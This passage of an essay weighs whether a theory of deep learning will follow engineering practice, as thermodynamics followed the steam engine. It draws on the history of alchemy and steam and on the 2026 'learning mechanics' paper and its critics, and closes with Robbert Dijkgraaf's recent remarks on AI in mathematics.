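The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe did much to overturn that view. In a 1998 paper, they argued that "alchemy" and "chemistry" meant much the same thing until the late seventeenth century, and that later writers had applied the distinction to earlier periods. They prefer the old spelling "chymistry" for the whole subject. Their book *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002) examines the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, an alchemist who taught Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry. Starkey planned his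 experiments, weighed his materials and revised his ideas when a process failed.

Principe, who is also a chemist, has repeated some of the old recipes. One from around 1600 was for making a golden glass from antimony, but he got only a grey lump when he used pure materials. The recipe called for Hungarian ore, and when he used ore from that region, he got the glass. The ore contained a little quartz, which the glass needed to form. The alchemist had a reliable method without knowing why it worked, which closely resembles the tricks that Rahimi complained about.

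Later chemists dropped the alchemists' cover names and secrecy, and eventually the hope of making gold by chemical means. They kept the furnaces and stills, the methods of purifying and assaying metals, and the habit of weighing things, which turned out to matter most. Van Lunteren recounts that in the late eighteenth century Antoine Lavoisier used precision balances to show that metals and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, contrary to the theory of the time.

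This reappraisal helps Dijkgraaf less than he supposes. He describes research before the seventeenth century as mostly "nonsystematic experimentation and theorizing". But the alchemists Newman and Principe describe, at least the better ones of the early modern period, were fairly systematic and had theories about what metals are made of. Their successors replaced bad theories with better ones rather than supplying a theory where there had been none. Alchemists also never made gold, so chemistry had no success there to explain. If deep learning followed this example closely, a later theory might explain some of its techniques but show that one of its main ambitions was impossible.

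### Whether theory can follow or will follow

Dijkgraaf chose all three cases because a theory eventually followed. He could have found three such cases whether theory follows practice nine times in ten or one time in ten. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and well over 150 years later researchers still disagreed about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. A fair test would list technologies that worked before anyone understood them and count how many later got a theory, but Dijkgraaf doesn't do this. His best defence is that a widely used technology gives theorists something reliable to study and gives other people a reason to fund them. That should improve the odds of a theory, though nobody can say by how much.

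Theory has also come first. In 1917, Einstein worked out that light of the right frequency can make an excited atom emit more light of the same kind. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow described in 1958 how to build a device on this principle, and Theodore Maiman had the first laser running in 1960. Dijkgraaf's own GPS example also has theory coming first, so the laser counts more against LeCun, who thought the artefact had almost always come first. Baracca argues that technique led science only in the first phase of industrialisation, and that the order reversed in the second half of the nineteenth century. If he is right, Dijkgraaf's best example comes from a period when his pattern was unusually common.

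The long delays in these examples are also awkward for the argument. Newcomen's engine preceded Carnot's book by 112 years, and alchemists worked for well over a thousand years before Lavoisier. Defenders can fairly reply that there are now far more scientists, with far better instruments, but these don't always produce an explanation quickly. In 1986, physicists found a family of ceramics that superconduct at unexpectedly high temperatures, and more than thirty years later they had no agreed explanation. Deep learning has dominated its field only since 2012, so the lack of a full theory by 2026 would be no evidence against Dijkgraaf. But his prediction is very hard to prove wrong because it has no deadline.

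Machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert rejects the historical comparison. He told VentureBeat that earlier engineering "was built atop natural science", so engineers understood the mechanisms. He gives the example of a dam, whose size doesn't matter because theory captures its basic dynamics. But he says nobody knows how to scientifically investigate something as big as a large language model.

This is too strong as history. People built dams for thousands of years before there was a theory of fluids, and Newcomen's engine worked long before anyone understood heat. Size also matters, as Froude's separate rules for waves and friction show. But Gilbert is partly right about steam. Newcomen's contemporaries knew what pushed the piston, even if they didn't know how much coal it should take. Deep learning researchers similarly know how to lower the loss, using the calculus behind gradient descent.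 That calculus doesn't explain why the trained network then does well on new examples, which seems a larger gap than Newcomen's.

Gilbert also told VentureBeat that alchemy was secretive, with no peer review or public sharing of results, and that much of today's closed AI research is the same. The history of steam supports him here. Watt's firm measured its engines with an instrument that plotted the steam's pressure against its volume, and kept the method secret for about 25 years. Carnot wrote his book without such diagrams. Émile Clapeyron used them in 1834 to put Carnot's argument into mathematical form, and Kelvin first learned of the argument through Clapeyron.

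The steam example alone is therefore enough to support Dijkgraaf's claim that theory can follow practice, but none of his examples show that it will. They also suggest that using a technology for a long time isn't enough to produce a theory. The theories owed a great deal to people who carefully measured a working practice. Smeaton compared engines by the coal they burned, Froude towed models at controlled speeds, and Lavoisier weighed what he burned.

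## Has a theory of deep learning followed?

By December 2026, parts of a theory had followed. Researchers could solve some simplified networks exactly and had found several regularities that hold across many real ones. They still had no general account of why a trained network does well on new examples, and most engineers worked without much help from theory.

Four months before Dijkgraaf's column, Roberts and Yaida (2021) also compared neural networks with steam engines in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. They called the steam engine "perhaps the original black box" and tried to build the kind of theory Dijkgraaf hoped for. Their book, based on research with Boris Hanin, quotes Carnot's complaint that the theory of steam engines "is very little understood". A joke caption has Carnot commenting on the need for a theory of deep learning.

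Roberts and Yaida also noticed a difference between the two cases. Thermodynamics described the large-scale behavior of steam, and physicists only later derived its laws from the motion of molecules, whose existence was still in dispute. People design the units of a neural network, so they know the small-scale rules but lack the large-scale ones that would explain why training produces one function and not another. Roberts and Yaida start from a network with infinitely wide layers, where the effects of single units average out, and then correct for finite width. The inner layers of this infinite network, unlike those of real networks, don't learn useful representations of the data. The corrections restore that ability.

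One of Rahimi's complaints from 2017 had received a partial answer by then. Engineers used to say that batch normalisation helps because it stops the numbers entering each layer from drifting as the earlier layers change. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise after the normalisation, so that the numbers drifted more than in an ordinary network. The networks still trained about as well. The researchers found that the technique makes the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point is a better guide to the slope a step away. Their evidence against the old explanation was stronger than their evidence for the new one, but the noise test was the sort of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for.

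### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) makes the boldest claim so far, that a theory is emerging and that it looks like a branch of physics. The paper calls it learning mechanics. During training, the slopes of the loss move the weights as forces move objects through space. The theory would predict averages over many weights and examples, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. LeCun called for something similar in 2019, a thermodynamics of learning.

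Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because neural networks are easy to measure. A researcher can record every weight and slope at every step, then rerun the experiment with one thing changed. They see complexity as the obstacle, since nothing about the process is hidden. They offer five lines of evidence: networks simple enough to solve, limits in which large networks become simple, laws found by measurement, progress in understanding training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

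The solvable networks include the kind that Rahimi used in his speech, with layers that only multiply and add. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had worked out in 2014 how such networks train, given suitable data and starting weights. Their solution splits the network into separate pairs of weights, a and b, one pair for each pattern in the data. If the pattern has strength s, the pair has to reach ab = s, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². Suppose a and b start out equal and the steps are tiny. Then the product u = ab grows at the rate

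2u(s − u)

u grows slowly while it is near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If u starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 gets halfway to its target at time 0.46, and a pattern of strength 1 does so at time 3.45. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has covered only 0.25 per cent of the distance. The network therefore learns in stages, strongest pattern first. Researchers often see something similar in realistic networks, which tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

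Infinitely wide networks behave less uniformly than the first results suggested, depending on how their output is scaled. Dividing the output by the square root of the width means the weights hardly move during training, although the output changes a lot. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they can solve it. Dividing by the full width means the weights have to move further to compensate, so the inner layers adapt to the data and can learn useful representations. This is called the rich regime.

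That finding helps engineers choose settings such as the step size before training. Trying many values on a very large model is expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues used the theory of wide networks to work out how the settings should change with width to keep a network in the rich regime. With their rules, the best step size stays nearly constant as width grows, so an engineer can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

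Physicists have also suggested why training so rarely gets stuck. According to LeCun, the field once abandoned neural networks because nobody could guarantee that gradient descent would reach a good low point. Ganguli, an applied physicist at Stanford, points out in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss at a low point must curve upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, only about one level spot in 10^30 would be a low point, and networks have billions of directions. The odds differ in real networks, where upward curves become more common as the loss falls. This helps training because the low points that do exist mostly have a low loss. Ganguli says only that this "may play a key role".

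The laws found by measurement resemble Boyle's law more than Carnot's argument. In the best known, called scaling laws, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the amount of computing. If the exponent for data were 0.1, for example, halving the loss would take 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data. Companies use these laws to plan their spending, but theorists cannot reliably calculate the exponents in advance. Ganguli writes that an explanation of how the loss of language models depends on data has recently emerged. Simon and colleagues are more guarded and list the exponents among their open problems. I expect a mature theory to predict these exponents, because they depend on the data, the network and the training procedure together.

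Simon and colleagues also find it encouraging that very different networks end up alike. Two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If many systems behave similarly, a simple explanation may cover them all. But recent work has shown that the apparent similarity of representations depends heavily on the measure used, so this is the weakest part of the case.

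### The edge of stability

The curvature of the loss is a better example of what the new theory can do. On a bowl-shaped loss, each step multiplies the error by 1 − step size × c, where c is the curvature. With a step size of 0.01, this factor reaches −1 when the curvature is 2/0.01 = 200. At a curvature of 190 the factor is −0.9, so the error changes sign at every step but shrinks. At 250 it is −1.5, and the error grows to about 58 times its original size in ten steps.

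Jeremy Cohen, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and several colleagues found in 2021 that training can work even when the curvature doesn't stay safely below 200, contrary to what one would expect. They trained three kinds of network to classify small photographs, using all the data for every step, and tracked the largest curvature of the loss. The curvature rose to about 2 divided by the step size, then hovered there or slightly above. The loss jumped around but kept falling over longer stretches.

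On a perfect bowl this would be impossible, because the curvature is the same everywhere. A loss with just two weights, x and c, shows how a network can get away with it:

loss = ½c(x² − 1)

Here the weight c is itself the curvature in the x direction. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − 0.01c) × x

new c = c + 0.005 × (1 − x²)

While x is small, the curvature c rises slowly. Once c passes 200, x flips its sign at every step and grows in size. When this oscillation carries x beyond 1 in either direction, c starts to fall, and x shrinks again after c drops below 200.

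Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the losses of real networks have a similar link between oscillation and curvature. Later calculations by Cohen, Damian and others closely match the measured path of the weights. Recht guessed that gradient descent does well because people drop the networks it can't train. Even within one network, gradient descent also moves towards regions where its step size is just about tolerable.

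There are two large gaps. The small example is built so that curvature rises, and nobody has explained quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks. Most engineers also use small random batches of data and more elaborate procedures than plain gradient descent, and theorists have only partly extended the results to these methods.

### Whether the theory is any use

Simon and colleagues concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They think the mysteries are arguably deeper now than ten or twenty years ago. More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, they describe work on large models as "more alchemy than science".

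They still want a theory, for scientific, practical and safety reasons. The scientific reason is close to Dijkgraaf's. They cite the steam engine and thermodynamics, and add that the theory of flight, which aeroplanes helped to motivate, later explained how birds fly. A theory of neural networks might likewise help explain the brain. The practical reason is that a theory could replace some of the trial and error and make training cheaper. On safety, they argue that a technology nobody can describe clearly is difficult to regulate. They also hope a theory would give a firmer basis to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes inside.

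The paper answers several objections. One is that researchers have had decades to find a theory. The paper replies that today's networks are recent, that far more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The history of thermodynamics supports the last point. The paper acknowledges that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but says theories of the building blocks should be useful sooner, as with Yang's rules for the step size.

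*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the paper more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment and says the field has "yielded little practical fruit". The reviewer thinks it has mainly produced more research of the same kind, which explains effects that people already knew about. The reviewer accepts the rules for the step size as an exception, but says that experiments or toy models can also produce them. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this sort had not helped them with large language models.

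This describes the present fairly but is a weaker argument about the future. Carnot's theory also mostly explained what engine builders were already doing, and about seventy years passed before Diesel designed an engine around it. The paper does promise practical benefits, though, so asking for more of those benefits is reasonable.

The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics isn't meant to cover all of deep learning, because it won't show which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues say much the same, comparing their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. That seems a sensible division of labour, and thermodynamics is still a theory even though it doesn't cover the design of valves. But Lucie, the mortgage applicant in Cappelen and Dever's book, could not learn from learning mechanics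 alone why the bank's network gave her 550.

Some people think the missing theory is mostly about data. In 2016, researchers showed that ordinary networks can memorise training examples with random labels, which teaches them nothing about new examples. The same networks do well on new examples when trained with real labels, so the difference must depend partly on the data. A commenter on the review concluded that theorists have been looking in the wrong place. The reviewer answered that the learner matters too, since a rock can't generalise however much data it gets. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it, but they have made much more progress on the second.

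*Thoughts on learning mechanics* is more sympathetic, and is by a researcher in the area. The author feels able to say what the common training procedures do, but not how this relates to why networks generalise. One popular answer is that training finds flat regions of the loss, and that networks in those regions generalise better. The author suspects that flatness is only a stand-in for a more basic property that nobody has identified. I think this is the most important gap, because a network that did well only on its training examples would be of little use.

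The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect human experts to stay involved. That prediction looks less secure after OpenAI's agents found a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September. Experiments on neural networks are also inexpensive and easy to repeat, which should suit such agents. Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, whether people or AI find it.

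Ganguli sees "a fierce urgency" in this. People barely understand the capabilities and weaknesses of AI systems, and he wants a science of them so that the systems will be trustworthy. One of his examples is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Researchers have known about these images for more than a decade but have not solved the problem.

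Ganguli adds that similarly designed inputs still fool modern language models. Image classifiers also confidently identify a cat or a dog in pictures that look like pure noise to people. He concludes that AI perceives and thinks in a fundamentally different and less robust way than people do.

### Dijkgraaf in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Dijkgraaf was back at the University of Amsterdam and president of the International Science Council. In early November he went on Dutch radio to discuss an OpenAI model that had produced some 700 solutions to mathematical problems. NPO Radio 1's *Robbert Dijkgraaf over wiskundige AI-doorbraak* reports that he called this perhaps the most historic event in mathematics so far. One mathematician was in tears after waking up to find that the model had solved everything he planned to do in the coming years, a reaction Dijkgraaf did not find exaggerated.

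He compared the experience to being given the last line of a thriller instead of the whole book. He said mathematics is much more than solving problems, because it also involves understanding how its structures fit together. He called AI "a very bad colleague" that takes in everyone's work and gives nobody credit. He also worried that one or two technology companies own AI and could keep the best version for themselves, whereas powerful scientific tools have usually been a kind of public property.

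Dijkgraaf took up the theme again in *Oud-minister Robbert Dijkgraaf*, an interview in the 26 November issue of Mare, Leiden University's weekly. The interview preceded his Huizinga Lecture, an annual lecture on culture, in Leiden on 3 December. He says he has tried AI on his own mathematical problems a few times and was impressed. He wonders whether mathematicians have defined themselves too much by the problems they solve and too little by their view of the whole landscape. A helicopter gets to the top of a mountain faster than a climber, he says, but misses the views on the way. He also worries that people who get easy answers from AI will stop asking further questions or checking the answers.

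In 2021 Dijkgraaf feared that science would become a black box, with correct predictions that nobody could explain. A mathematical proof differs because people can read it. In 2026 he worries that people may lose the habit of looking for themselves, or lose the chance if companies keep the tools private. A better theory of deep learning would do little to prevent either.

He has also changed what he uses AI to illustrate. In the essay it was an example of practical tinkering that might lead to theory. In the Mare interview he presents it as the product of a history going back to the 1980s, and as evidence that the great breakthroughs come from curious people who follow paths everyone else considers dead ends. The organisers' announcement, MdNL's *55e Huizingalezing door Robbert Dijkgraaf* (2026), describes science as suffering from "the curse of its application" and calls for its liberation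 from the useful. This position is much closer to Flexner's than to that of Dijkgraaf's essay, which reversed Flexner's title.
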